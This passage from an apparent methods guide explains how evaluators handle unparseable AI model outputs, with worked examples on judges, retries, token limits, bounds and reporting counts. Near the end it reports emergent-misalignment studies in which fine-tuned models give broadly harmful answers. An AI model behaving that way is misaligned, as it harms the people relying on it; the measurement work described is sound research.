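| Worked examples | 97.3 | 97.3 | 100.0 |

xFinder helped most when the models wrote out their reasoning, but that was also where it fell furthest short of the human readers. Most of its disagreements with them involved replies in which the humans saw no valid answer and xFinder returned one anyway.

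Molfese and colleagues suspected that xFinder was sometimes answering the question itself. To test this, they gave it replies that did not settle on any option. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the larger xFinder assigned an option to 67.6% of one type of these replies, and 82.3% of those options were correct. Random guessing among four options would be right about 25% of the time. In a test of social bias, an extractor that did this would record its own answers as the tested model's, most often for models that hedge.

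MedVision, a benchmark in which models measure and locate things in medical images, publishes scores that count an answer only if the model puts it between answer tags. MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing* describes a second reading of the responses by another model, Gemma 4 31B, which sees neither the image nor the correct answer. This judge must quote the sentence that contains the answer. A program then finds the quotation in the original response and reads the number from it, so the judge can't introduce a number that the tested model never wrote.

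The table gives results for 18 models. The last column, calculated from the other figures, is the share of rejected responses that the second reading recovered.

| Task | Responses | Parsed by the strict pattern | Parsed after the second reading | Rejected responses recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour and lesion size | 43,938 | 77.0% | 89.7% | 55% |
| Angles and distances | 37,080 | 73.8% | 90.1% | 62% |
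| Detection | 415,278 | 93.4% | 98.4% | 76% |

MedVision calls these percentages success rates, but they count responses with a readable answer, whether or not the answer is right. For Llama-3.2-11B, the figure on the first task rose from 14.5% to 97.9%, so nearly all of its apparent failures were due to formatting. Across all the models, the second reading recovered most of the missing labels, though only a narrow majority on tumour and lesion size. The judge failed on about 0.4% of all responses, so a few more answers may be recoverable. MedVision warns that the judge's output can change between runs on identical hardware, and recommends that evaluators save and publish the first set of readings.

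### When there is no verdict to read

Cichoń and Dmitruk had three open models judge every output in their main set, including those with a clear verdict line. For a typical model, the judges agreed with that line on 99.9%, 96.8% and 99.9% of the outputs that had one. An evaluator might take this as proof that the judges could also be trusted on outputs without a clear verdict line.

About 5,200 outputs had no verdict line, and the judges returned a verdict for more than 99% of them. The share labelled "vulnerable" ranged from 44% to 57% across judges, so two of the judges must have disagreed on at least 13% of these outputs, or nearly 700. The judges' near-perfect record on clear outputs didn't predict this disagreement, because the verdicts in those outputs were plain enough to read without a judge.

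Some of these verdicts did recover an answer the model had given. VulnLLM-R-7B wrote "Correct Answer: vulnerable", a format from its training, for 27% of functions. The pattern missed these answers, and using a judge to read them raised the model's score from 7% to 12% of pairs. But other outputs were empty. Cichoń and Dmitruk used Grok 4.3 as an additional judge, and it answered "not vulnerable" for all 86 of the empty outputs it read.

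The wording of the judge's prompt probably contributed. The judge had to answer "true" or "false" to whether the analysis concluded that the function was vulnerable. "False" is literally correct for an empty analysis, but the evaluation then records that the tested model found the function not vulnerable. Similarly, a safety judge that must say whether a reply helped with a harmful request would count a blank reply as safe, and the evaluator would seem to have recovered every label. Giving the judge another option for outputs that reach no conclusion, as MedVision does, fixes this particular problem.

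### Asking the tested model again

An evaluator can ask the model to state its answer again instead of searching the reply for it. Jo and colleagues gave each model the original question and its own earlier output, followed by "Answer:", with its reasoning mode turned off. On MMLU, five reasoning models scored 1.2 to 5.0 points higher this way than with the best extraction rule for each. Qwen3-32B rose from 82.1% to 87.1% and overtook Qwen3-14B, which rose from 83.8% to 85.0%.

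Jo and colleagues treat the new ranking as a sign that the method is more accurate, because larger models in a family usually score higher. This argument is weak, since a test is meant to find out which model is better. Their stronger evidence comes from reading 300 outputs on which the rule and the regenerated answer disagreed. The regenerated answer matched the human reading far more often. On GSM8K, though, the regenerated answer was right in 16.3% of the disagreements they checked and the rule in 6.1%, so neither was right in most of them.

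Regeneration also produces answers when the reasoning never finished, which happened in between 2.8% and 6.8% of the outputs, mostly because the model had begun to repeat itself. Jo and colleagues count this as an advantage, as they do the fact that these answers were more accurate than the ones the rules produced. But if the reasoning had not reached a conclusion, the model produced the answer in response to the new request.

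The results also show that the final answer can depend on which model writes it. R1-Llama-8B scored 68.8% on MMLU when it completed its own reasoning and 72.5% when Qwen3-8B completed it. The scores alone don't establish whether Qwen3-8B was better at finding R1-Llama's conclusions or corrected some of them.

*A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter procedure. The procedure keeps the original reasoning fixed and lets an extractor change only the final answer. If the reasoning supports the new answer, the change is recorded as a correction to the extraction, not as better reasoning by the model.

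### Sending the same prompt again

Some evaluators discard an unreadable reply and request a new one. *QuantiPhy* resubmits a question up to five times if the request fails or the reply can't be parsed. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) asks models to judge whether a robot keeps clear of certain objects. It retries once, adding a reminder to reply only in the required data format.

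Resubmission can raise the parse rate without removing any bias. Suppose that each time a model receives a harmful request, it is equally likely to refuse in one line or comply at length, so its true unsafe rate is 50%. The parser can read every refusal but only 40% of the long replies. On the first attempt, 70% of the replies parse, and 20 of every 70 parsed replies are unsafe, so excluding the unparseable replies gives an unsafe rate of 28.6%.

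Suppose the evaluator makes up to five attempts and keeps the first reply that parses. The parse rate rises to 99.8%, but the reported unsafe rate is still 28.6%, because each new attempt selects for refusals as strongly as the first did. A reader who saw only the final parse rate would have no reason to suspect a problem. Saving the failed first attempts would let the evaluator check whether they were less safe than their replacements.

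### A larger token limit

When an output stopped at the token limit, the model may not have given its answer yet, and the obvious remedy is to raise the limit. Cichoń and Dmitruk ran GPT-5.2 with three limits. It gave no verdict line in 19.3% of outputs at 1,024 tokens, 0.6% at 4,096 and none at 32,768. The prompt asked for the verdict on the first line, so hidden reasoning presumably used up the limit before the visible reply began.

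The extra labels had no clear effect on GPT-5.2's score. On 90 pairs that the model attempted at both token limits, it got 6.7% right at 1,024 tokens and 8.9% at 32,768. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of 2.2 points to a rise of 6.7, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible.

Other models need a much higher token limit. DeepSeek-R1 still lacked a verdict in 11.0% of outputs at 4,096 tokens, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached the limit in 10% of its outputs even at 32,768. V4-Flash was truncated more often on harder questions. When Rashid and Kellis (2026), in *Retrieved but not ranked*, gave it competition mathematics problems and repeatedly raised the limit, truncation fell from 80% to 50% and then to 31%, where it remained at 32,768 tokens. They suggest that truncation depends at least as much on the difficulty of the problem as on the limit.

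In the final run of 210 problems without added context, 146 answers finished and 64 were truncated. The main grader marked 144 of the finished answers correct but only 2 of the truncated ones. Even after all the increases in the output limit, excluding the truncated answers would have raised accuracy by 29 points, from 69.5% to 98.6%.

A parser can also extract an answer from a reply that was cut off before the model has chosen one. Rashid and Kellis used GLM-5.2 as a judge and asked it to reason before choosing from ten numbered problems. It ran out of tokens while still reasoning in 63.3% of 2,000 replies, but the parser found a choice in these replies too. They discovered this only because they had recorded why each output ended, and they discarded the whole set.

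### Required formats

An evaluator can also try to prevent parse failures by specifying the output format in advance. The simplest way is to put an instruction in the prompt. A stronger method is constrained decoding, in which the software running the model blocks any token that would break the format. Every completed output is then well formed, but an output can still be cut off at the token limit. Constrained decoding can also force a model to choose an answer when it would otherwise have declined, unless the format includes a way to decline.

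Molfese and colleagues tested the effect of telling models to reply with "Answer:" and a letter. The instruction raised the patterns' agreement with human readers from 90.7 to 97.9. But average accuracy, as scored with xFinder, was 1.7 points lower than with no format instruction, and 2.5 points lower on science and mathematics questions. They think the instruction discourages models from reasoning before they answer. If so, an evaluator who adds it gets more labels but measures slightly different behaviour.

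The instruction also works much better for some models than for others. On the easier part of ARC, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that their patterns failed on 98.7% of EuroLLM 1.7B's outputs and almost none of EuroLLM 9B's. Jo and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B scored 93.5% on GSM8K with a recommended format, its best result under any extraction rule, while R1-Llama-8B scored 54.8% with the same format and 69.2% with a looser pattern. A format requirement can make parse failures more common for some models than for others, even though every model receives the same prompt.

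### Reasoning switched off

The most drastic remedy is to stop the model from reasoning. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, asked eleven models about disputed inventions, such as who invented the radio. With its default settings and a limit of 1,500 tokens, GLM-5.1 gave a complete answer only about 23% of the time, because its reasoning often used up the limit. MiniMax-M2.7 gave one about 80% of the time.

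Guey and colleagues reran these two models with reasoning switched off. GLM-5.1 then completed about 95% of its answers and MiniMax-M2.7 about 99%. MiniMax also received a limit of 3,000 tokens, so switching off reasoning may not account for all of its improvement. When a question had several attempts, the researchers used the "cleanest available answer".

This gave them far more data, but about a different configuration. A person who uses GLM-5.1 with its default settings gets a model that reasons first, and its answers may differ. Jo and colleagues found that five models scored 3.7 to 11.8 points lower on MMLU without reasoning than with it. Reasoning could raise or lower a safety score, since it might help a model recognize a harmful request or comply with it more fully. Althoubi's Qwen3 results also showed that switching off reasoning doesn't always reduce truncation.

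For GLM-5.1, raising the token limit would have been better than switching off reasoning, if the budget allowed it, because it keeps the model's default behaviour. An evaluator who does switch off reasoning should label the score with that configuration.

### Recovered answers and created ones

An evaluator has recovered an answer if a reader can point to the words in the original output that state it. A parsing pattern that allows for bold type meets this test, as does a judge model that quotes words the evaluator can find in the output, but a verdict on an empty output fails it. A regenerated answer meets the test only if the original output had reached the same conclusion.

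The distinction matters most when a model declines to choose. Phi-4 often hedged in the cooperation study by Pires and colleagues, but if an evaluator asked it again and accepted only "good" or "bad", it would probably pick one. The evaluator would then have a verdict for every scenario but no record that the model had first declined to choose, which is the behaviour some safety tests are meant to measure.

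New outputs can still be useful evidence. An evaluator who raises the token limit and reruns every prompt has measured the model properly under the new limit. Rerunning only the failures means that the easy prompts are tested under the old limit and the hard prompts under the new one. The combined results are harder to interpret because they don't measure the model under either limit alone.

### Why every model needs the same treatment

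Repairing only the model that loses the most outputs can bias the comparison. If the evaluator writes extra patterns for V and none for T, V's score improves partly because the evaluator read its replies more carefully. Applying the repair to both models avoids this, and it usually has little effect on a model whose outputs already parse. When Cichoń and Dmitruk allowed for bold type, for instance, most models' scores did not change.

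Using the same judge on every model's parse failures still treats the models unequally, because a model with more parse failures is exposed to more of the judge's errors. Suppose V is actually unsafe on 8% of the 1,000 prompts and T on 10%, and that 8% of V's 400 parse failures are unsafe. If the judge wrongly labels 5% of safe outputs unsafe, it adds about 18 false unsafe labels for V. T has only ten parse failures, so the judge adds less than one on average. The table compares this with having the judge label every output.

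| Outputs the judge reads | V's reported unsafe rate | T's reported unsafe rate | V's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None needed, true labels known | 8.0% | 10.0% | 2.0 points |
| Parse failures only | 9.8% | 10.0% | 0.2 points |
| All outputs | 12.6% | 14.5% | 1.9 points |

If the judge reads only the outputs that the pattern couldn't parse, almost all of its errors affect V's score and remove most of V's lead, whereas if it reads every output, both scores are too high but the comparison is nearly right. An evaluator who cares about the ranking should therefore run the same judge on every output, including those the pattern could parse.

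Using a judge model to recover answers works only if the judge makes similar errors on each model. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's study, gpt-oss-120b, one of the three open judges, lowered GPT-5.2's score from 11.1% to 6.4% of pairs and GLM-4.7-Flash's from 13.2% to 5.7%, mainly by misclassifying "not vulnerable" verdicts as "vulnerable". Across all the models and judges, the median change was only 0.1 points. An evaluator can detect such a problem by having people label a sample of each model's outputs that includes enough parse failures to show how the judge handles them.

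## Whether the missing outputs differ from the parsed ones

The choice between excluding parse failures, counting them and trying to recover them depends largely on what the missing outputs contain. Evaluators can investigate what they contain, but the test they often use measures something else.

### What a chi-squared test can show

A chi-squared test checks whether some models or conditions fail more often than others. It compares the failures in each group with the number to expect if every group had the same failure rate. In the worked example, the terse model T lost 10 of 1,000 outputs and the verbose model V lost 400, so equal rates would mean 205 failures each. There are four counts, the failures and parsed outputs of each model. For each one, the evaluator squares the gap between the observed count O and the expected count E, divides by E, and adds up the results:

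χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

This gives 195²/205 + 195²/205 + 195²/795 + 195²/795, or about 467. With two groups, chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so V clearly fails more often than T.

The calculation uses no safety labels, so it can't show whether the missing outputs are less safe than the rest. If T and V had each lost 400 outputs, χ² would be zero whatever those outputs contained.

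An evaluator can learn more by testing whether parse failures are associated with something related to safety. T was unsafe about twice as often on the prompts where only V's output failed to parse as on the common subset, and the same formula gives a χ² of 14.3 for this difference. This is evidence against excluding V's failures, but it is indirect because V may not behave like T on those prompts. If the evaluator ran each prompt several times, V's own parsed answers to the same prompts would be better evidence.

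### Conditional replies in *AMEL*

*AMEL* tests whether a model's verdicts depend on the verdicts it gave earlier in the same conversation. Twelve models judged whether code was ready for use, whether an online comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. Each question came either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 others whose answers were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly split. The earlier questions shifted verdicts by a net of about five percentage points. The standardised effect, d, which is the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts, was −0.17. The paper explains the minus sign in two incompatible ways, so the direction of the effect is less clear than its size.

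About 7% of the responses had no readable verdict. Qwen3 30B (which failed on 28.4% of its responses) and Claude Opus 4.6 (22.3%) produced 68% of the failures. According to the paper, both tend to write conditional prose, such as "This depends on ...", which the parser can't reduce to "yes" or "no". The failure rate was 9.7% in fresh conversations and between 6.3% and 7.4% after earlier questions. This difference is far too large for chance (χ² = 96.6), even if treating ten repetitions of the same question as unrelated inflates the statistic somewhat.

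The missing replies may differ from the parsed ones. The effect of earlier verdicts was −0.36 on questions where a model's verdicts in fresh conversations varied most, and −0.15 where they never varied. A model that writes "This depends on" is probably unsure too, so exclusion may remove the replies that earlier verdicts would have influenced most. The paper's analysis of uncertainty can't settle this because it leaves out 1,308 of the 8,387 comparisons, in which fewer than five replies from the fresh conversations parsed.

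When *AMEL* repeats the main analysis without Opus, d is still −0.17. This shows that the average doesn't depend on Opus's readable replies, but gives no information about its unreadable ones. Qwen3 30B, which had more failures than Opus, stayed in the analysis. Its readable replies shifted in the opposite direction to the average, so removing it would probably have made the overall effect slightly larger.

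The paper also fills in every missing verdict twice, once to make the effect as small as possible and once to make it as large as possible. This gives a range for d from −0.025 to −0.32. Both estimates are negative, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the larger estimate is about thirteen times the smaller one. Even the sign is doubtful for the smaller estimate, because its p-value of about 0.02 would not pass the correction for 22 tests that the study applies to its main results. The range may also be too narrow, because it covers the same 8,387 comparisons as the main analysis. If any comparison had no readable replies, the paper left it out of both.

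*AMEL* considers both extremes implausible because each requires every missing verdict to push the result the same way. That objection is fair for the pooled effect, but the results for individual models are much less certain. Opus lost about 22% of its replies, and its failure rate did not differ significantly between conditions, so the worst-case bounds on its shift are about 45 points wide. The reported shift is only 4.1 points. The paper finds a slightly smaller effect for Opus (−0.17) than for Claude Haiku 4.5 (−0.22) and calls the difference suggestive at most. Opus's missing verdicts are another reason not to rely on that ranking.

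### Few failures and many

The worst-case bounds on a single score are as wide as the share of its labels that are missing. The bounds on a difference between two conditions are as wide as the sum of their missing shares.

Lo (2026), in *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, asked three models to recommend New York apartments to invented renters, each from a pool of 120 real listings. Of the 9,945 calls, 96.5% returned output that could be parsed. For 39.0% of the parsed recommendations, the pool contained another listing that was cheaper and closer to work and had at least as many bedrooms. If each failed call had contained as many recommendations as a parsed one, the figure for all calls would be between about 38% and 41%, depending on what the missing recommendations were. Choosing at random would give 55.1%, so the models did better than chance even at the top of that range.

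The same failure rate leaves more doubt about another of Lo's findings, that recommendations barely changed with cues to the renter's identity. In that part of the study, 209 of 6,840 calls (3.1%) failed. If two identity conditions each lost 3.1%, the bounds on the difference between them would be about six percentage points wide for any outcome measured as a percentage. The missing replies could hide a disparity of two or three points, so bounds narrow enough to confirm a large effect may still be too wide to show that there is no effect.

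In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026), the failures were far more common for one model. The models searched small collections of invented documents to answer a question. In the anchoring test, each model worked through 200 collections twice, once with the document supporting the wrong answer listed first on the first page of results and once with the document supporting the right answer listed first. The anchoring effect is the rise in wrong answers when the document supporting the wrong answer comes first. In the confirmation test, the user suggested a wrong answer before the search in one condition and nothing in the other. The confirmation effect is the loss of accuracy that results from the suggestion.

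| Model and test | Missing in each condition, of 200 | Effect in complete pairs | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, anchoring | 1 and 2 | +21.3 points | +20.0 to +21.5 |
| Claude Fable 5, anchoring | 40 and 34 | +9.6 points | −8.5 to +28.5 |
| Claude Fable 5, confirmation | 63 and 31 | not reported | −30.0 to +17.0 |

Fable returned empty responses in 19.6% of all its anchoring runs. In the two conditions in the table, the published figures imply that it adopted the wrong answer 45 times when the wrong document came first and 28 times when the right one came first. If all 34 missing responses in the second condition had been wrong and none of the 40 in the first had been, the totals would be 45 and 62. The effect would then be −8.5 points, meaning that listing the wrong document first made Fable more accurate. Xiao and Yu therefore treat the +9.6-point effect as purely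 descriptive.

A chi-squared test would not have detected a problem with the anchoring result. Comparing 40 failures with 34 gives a χ² of only 0.6, which could easily occur by chance. In the confirmation test, comparing 63 with 31 gives 14.2, and Xiao and Yu dropped Fable from that comparison because its failures depended on the condition. But the missing outputs could also reverse the anchoring result, even though its failure rates were nearly equal.

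For the other nine models, Xiao and Yu calculated bounds and also repeated their significance tests for every possible way of filling in the few missing answers. All nine anchoring effects remained significant. Unlike bounds on the effect alone, this check accounts for both chance variation and missing labels.

### Attrition that differs by model

*The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) tested whether emotional appeals sway eight models when they apply fixed rules, such as those for deciding on a loan. Each model was given the same decisions to make with an emotional story in the prompt and with a neutral passage of similar length. Out of an expected 2,160 decisions for each of three models, the results table lists 1,929 usable ones for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1,702 for Mistral-7B and 1,513 for Llama-3.3-70B. Between 11% and 30% of these models' decisions are therefore missing.

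Mistral-7B was the only model with a statistically significant effect. Its approval rate was 2.6 percentage points lower when the prompt contained an emotional story. But 24.6% of its decisions were missing in the neutral condition and 17.8% in the emotional one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (χ² = 14.8). Chun and Elkins calculated that the missing decisions could bias the result by up to 5.8 points in either direction, and they describe the finding as only suggestive.

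That caution is right, but the possible bias is larger than 5.8 points. Chun and Elkins call that figure a worst case, but it covers only the 63 extra failures they report in the neutral condition and leaves out the rest, as though they cancelled out between the conditions. If every missing decision could go either way, the bounds on Mistral-7B's effect would be about 42 points wide.

According to the main results, failure rates did not differ significantly between conditions for the other seven models, although according to a later passage this was true of only six of the eight. Llama-3.3-70B lost more decisions than Mistral-7B, so its bounds are even wider, at about 60 points, or about 37 points using the 18.5% loss given elsewhere in the paper. An evaluator who applied bounds only to models with a significant chi-squared result would have examined Mistral-7B but skipped Llama-3.3-70B,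 which had the most missing data.

Worst-case bounds are probably too pessimistic in this study. The rules fix the correct decision in each case, and only 2.9% of matched pairs of decisions differed between the emotional and neutral versions. Chun and Elkins ran each prompt 20 times, and a missing decision probably matched the model's other decisions on that prompt. This is a reason to fill in each missing decision from the other runs of that prompt, and to use the full bounds only for prompts where the runs disagree or few of them parsed.

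### Lee's trimming bounds

Economists commonly use a trimming method that Lee proposed in 2009 to get bounds narrower than the worst case. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, used it in an experiment with 388 employees of the clothing company Gap. Pairs of employees wrote a plan with an AI tool, either however they liked or under a fixed procedure. Pairs under the fixed procedure produced far fewer documents, so the finished documents from the two groups might not be comparable.

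Lee's method removes outcomes from the group that has more of them until its response rate matches the other group's. Removing the highest values gives one bound, and removing the lowest gives the other. In the worked example, this means removing 390 of T's 990 parsed outputs, leaving 600. If all 390 were safe, T's unsafe rate would be 99 out of 600, or 16.5%. If they included all 99 unsafe outputs, it would be zero. V's rate stays at 8.0%, so V could be anywhere from 8.5 points safer than T to 8.0 points less safe. This range is 16.5 points wide, compared with 41 points for the worst-case bounds.

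The method achieves this partly because Lee's bounds apply only to the always-responders, as Ghanem and colleagues explain. For T and V, these are the common subset, so an evaluator who ran both models on the same prompts doesn't need the method. The bounds also require monotonicity, the assumption that moving from one group to the other can only add responses or only remove them. Here, T's output would have to parse on every prompt where V's did.

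This assumption is doubtful when the groups are two different models, because one may fail to follow the answer format while the other runs out of tokens, and a prompt that causes one failure need not cause the other. In the worked example, V's output parsed on five prompts where the other model's did not, so the assumption is slightly violated.

Monotonicity can fail badly even when the model stays the same. Fable gave 160 usable answers in one anchoring condition and 166 in the other, so Lee's method would remove just six answers and put the effect between +10.6 and +14.4 points, a far narrower range than −8.5 to +28.5. But only 135 collections had a usable answer in both conditions. So Fable must have given a usable answer for 25 collections only when the wrong document came first, and for 31 only when the right one did. Under monotonicity, one of those numbers would be zero. Lee's range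 is narrow only because the two failure rates happen to be similar, which is also why the chi-squared test didn't detect the problem.

The monotonicity assumption is more reasonable when an evaluator raises a token limit and changes nothing else. An output that finished under the lower limit would also finish under the higher one, provided the model generates the same text both times.

### Labelling a sample by hand

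The direct way to find out whether the missing outputs differ is to read some of them. The evaluator draws a random sample of each model's failures, and people label them by the rule used for the parsed outputs, ideally without knowing which model wrote which. They should also label a sample of parsed outputs, because otherwise a difference might arise only from people being stricter than the automatic labels. If they found 20 unsafe outputs among 100 of V's failures and 8 among 100 of its parsed outputs, χ² would be 6.0. Because this test uses safety labels, it does measure whether the failures are less safe.

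The sample also narrows the range for V's score. Suppose V has F failures and the evaluator labels n of them at random, finding a share m unsafe. The 95% margin around m is approximately

1.96 · √( m(1 − m)/n · (F − n)/(F − 1) )

The last fraction shrinks the margin as the sample approaches the full set of failures. V's 400 failures make up 40% of its outputs, so multiplying the margin by 0.4 gives the uncertainty in V's overall unsafe rate. The table assumes that 20% of the sample is unsafe.

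| Failures labelled | Worst-case bounds for V | 95% range for V |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% to 44.8% | none |
| 50 | 5.8% to 40.8% | 8.6% to 17.0% |
| 100 | 6.8% to 36.8% | 10.1% to 15.5% |
| 200 | 8.8% to 28.8% | 11.2% to 14.4% |
| 400 | 12.8% | 12.8% |

The range in the middle column holds whatever the unread outputs contain, so 100 labels narrow it by only ten points. The range in the last column depends on the sample being random, and 50 labels reduce it from 40 points to about 8. If the evaluator instead reads the shortest failures, or the easiest to label, only the middle column applies.

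T's unsafe rate lies between 9.9% and 10.9%, so 200 labels would show that V is less safe on these prompts. Reading T's ten failures too would save much of that work. If one of the ten was unsafe, T's rate would be 10.0%, and 100 labels for V would be just enough. If only 8% of V's sample was unsafe, 100 labels would put V's rate between 6.2% and 9.8%, showing that V is safer. The number of labels needed rises sharply when the unsafe rate among V's failures is close to 13%, where the two models tie, and even 300 might not separate them.

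Even a human reader cannot label some outputs. Readers of the conditional replies in *AMEL* would need a third option for replies that reach no verdict, and if a large share of replies fell into it, "yes" and "no" would be the wrong categories for that model. A truncated output can be labelled only for what it contains before the cut. Fable's missing responses were empty, so hand-labelling could not have narrowed Xiao and Yu's bounds.

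## What to report so that readers can apply another rule

Readers who disagree with an evaluator's rule for parse failures can apply a different one only if the evaluator publishes enough data. A percentage alone is not enough, because an unsafe rate of 8.0% could mean 48 unsafe outputs out of 600 or 80 out of 1,000. A short table of counts is enough for most other rules, and a file with one line per output covers most of the rest.

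### The outcome counts

For each model and condition, the evaluator should report how many outputs were requested and what happened to them. The table shows this for the terse model T and the verbose model V from the worked example, with an invented breakdown of their missing outputs.

| Outcome | T | V |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Parsed, safe | 891 | 552 |
| Parsed, unsafe | 99 | 48 |
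| Truncated, no label | 1 | 280 |
| Empty | 0 | 40 |
| Refused to choose, no label | 3 | 30 |
| Otherwise unparsed | 6 | 50 |

Each output belongs in exactly one row below the first, so the counts in those rows must add up to the number of outputs requested. A refusal that the parser or judge labelled safe counts as a safe output. If a judge supplies the labels, its own failures need a separate row.

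A reader can now calculate the unsafe rate under any of these rules.

| Rule | T | V |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude all failures | 10.0% | 8.0% |
| Count all failures as safe | 9.9% | 4.8% |
| Count all failures as unsafe | 10.9% | 44.8% |
| Count empty outputs and refusals as safe, exclude other failures | 10.0% | 7.2% |
| Count empty outputs and refusals as safe, other failures as unsafe | 10.6% | 37.8% |

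Readers need the breakdown by cause to calculate the last two rows. A reader who accepts that blank outputs and refusals are harmless can lower V's worst case from 44.8% to 37.8%. Readers can also calculate the parse rates, the flip point and the chi-squared test from the counts.

To compare the models on the common subset, the prompts where both models' outputs parsed, readers need a file that lists the outcome for every prompt and model. The counts alone show only that this subset has between 590 and 600 prompts, that T's unsafe rate on it is between 0% and 16.8%, and that V's is between 6.4% and 8.1%. T's range is wide because any number of T's 99 unsafe outputs could be on prompts where V's output didn't parse. The file would give the actual rates, which are 7.1% for T and 7.9% for V. If it also includes the severity of each prompt, readers can reweight the results.

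The file should record why each output stopped. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, studied biases in models' numerical estimates. In one part of the study, four replies broke off during a calculation. The saved records had neither the stopping reason nor the token count, so Jhang could only mark these replies as invalid. Evaluators should also note which parsed outputs reached the token limit, because their labels may come from unfinished reasoning.

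Papers should report retries separately from exclusions. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), models played 100 characters and answered a questionnaire with ratings from 0 to 5. If a reply did not begin with a valid rating, the researchers asked again, up to ten times, before reading the reply themselves. They kept 360,009 ratings from 12 versions of the models and excluded 26. That count covers only the failures that remained after these steps, so it doesn't show how often a model failed on the first attempt. Jhang reports first-attempt results for one later experiment, in which 2,556 of 2,560 calls parsed.

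### One test scored three ways

In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) describe in unusual detail how truncation affects a comparison. They tested four open models on 2,017 questions under seven token limits, from 64 to 4,096, producing 56,476 outputs. The questions cover mathematics and science, not safety, but the same scoring rules apply.

One study scored each model on all the questions, counting truncated answers as wrong, and on only the questions where that model finished its answer. It also compared the models on the questions that all four finished. On GPQA-Diamond, a limit of 4,096 tokens cut off 59.7% of Qwen-3 32B's answers but only 0.5% of LLaMA-3.3 70B's.

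| Test, at 4,096 tokens | Leader on all questions | Leader on questions all four finished |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-OSS 20B, 94.9% | GPT-OSS 20B, 95.9% (1,264 of 1,319 questions) |
| MATH-500 | GPT-OSS 20B, 70.8% | Qwen-3 32B, 86.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | GPT-OSS 20B, 51.0% | GPT-OSS 20B, 85.9% (71 of 198 questions) |

The leader on MATH-500 changes with the scoring rule. Guedes de Souza and Panisson conclude that GPT-OSS led when all questions were counted because it finished more answers, not because it reasoned better. But its lead over LLaMA-3.3 70B was only 3.7 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.11). Qwen led under the other rule with 86.7%, but they don't report the runner-up's score or the number of questions, so the strength of that lead is unclear too.

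On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-OSS stays in first place, but the order below it changes. Qwen finished about 80 answers and scored 64.8% on the 71 common questions, so it got 46 of those right. With the other nine, it had at most 55 correct answers, or 28% of all 198 questions, while LLaMA-3.3 70B scored 50.0%. Among finished answers, however, Qwen was right between about 58% and 69% of the time and LLaMA about 50%. Readers would not need this arithmetic if Guedes de Souza and Panisson had included a table of counts, but they present the GPQA scores for finished answers in a chart.

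The common questions were also much easier than the rest. GPT-OSS answered 85.9% of them correctly but only about 31% of the other 127, counting any of its own truncated answers there as wrong. A reader who saw only the first figure would greatly overestimate how well it does on this test.

Papers should report the token limit next to every score, because the limit can change which model scores higher. On MATH-500, LLaMA-3.3 70B led GPT-OSS by 15.1 points with a limit of 1,024 tokens but trailed it by 3.7 points with a limit of 4,096.

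Evaluators should also record which provider ran the model. Guedes de Souza and Panisson found questions that a model got right under a low limit and wrong under a higher one, which they call overthinking. For Qwen on GSM8K, leaving out truncated answers reduced the share of such questions from 11.7% to 3.3%. The limit probably didn't cause the remaining cases, because the published prompts don't mention it and the models ran at temperature zero, which is meant to make a model repeat the same output. An answer that finished under the low limit should therefore have stayed the same under the higher one. The NAAIMES guide warns that outputs can vary even at temperature zero and that providers may serve the same model differently. Three of the four models in the study ran through one or two providers and the fourth through three, so differences in how they ran could explain some of the changes.

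### Both denominators

When a full table won't fit, an evaluator can give the unsafe rate twice, once with failures counted as unsafe and once with failures excluded. Gringras includes such a comparison in an appendix titled "ITT vs. PP Scorecard" (intention-to-treat versus per-protocol). With both rates, readers could spot a case like Gemini 3 Pro, whose rank depended on the rule.

The two rates also reveal the parse rate. If u is the unsafe rate with failures excluded and w is the rate with failures counted as unsafe, the parse rate is

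p = (1 − w)/(1 − u)

For V, u is (1 − 0.448)/(1 − 0.08), or 60%. Multiplying p by u gives 4.8%, the rate with failures counted as safe. Readers can therefore recover both worst-case bounds from two published numbers, but they can't tell from those numbers why the outputs failed.

Researchers studying "emergent misalignment" face the same choice of denominator when they filter out incoherent answers. Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour across many topics that appears after a model is trained further on one narrow topic. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, used a judge to score answers for coherence and alignment, and counted an answer as misaligned if it scored above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment.

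After training on a set of aesthetic preferences, the model gave 1,200 answers, of which 918 were coherent and 54 were misaligned. The misaligned answers were 5.9% of the coherent answers but 4.5% of all answers. After training on scatological preferences, 1,039 of its 1,200 answers were coherent and 47 were misaligned, which is 4.5% of the coherent answers and 3.9% of all answers. The paper compares its percentages with the 4.01% that Kaczér and colleagues found after training a model on deliberately harmful code. The scatological result is higher than 4.01% as a share of coherent answers and lower as a share of all answers, so the comparison is meaningful only if both studies use the same denominator. Readers can check this when a study publishes the misaligned, coherent and total counts for every condition.

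*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) uses almost the same thresholds but reports misaligned answers as a share of all judged answers. With that denominator, training that made a model incoherent could make it seem safer. Nadaf also reports coherence, which largely rules out that explanation for the main result. When Nadaf blocked part of a model's internal activity during training, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while average coherence rose from 85.9 to 96.3 out of 100.

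Nadaf also names the set of questions behind every rate, because a reader who knows the denominators of two rates can still be misled if the questions differ. Betley and colleagues, who discovered emergent misalignment, found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions but only 6% on 48 questions they had registered in advance.

### Rules fixed in advance

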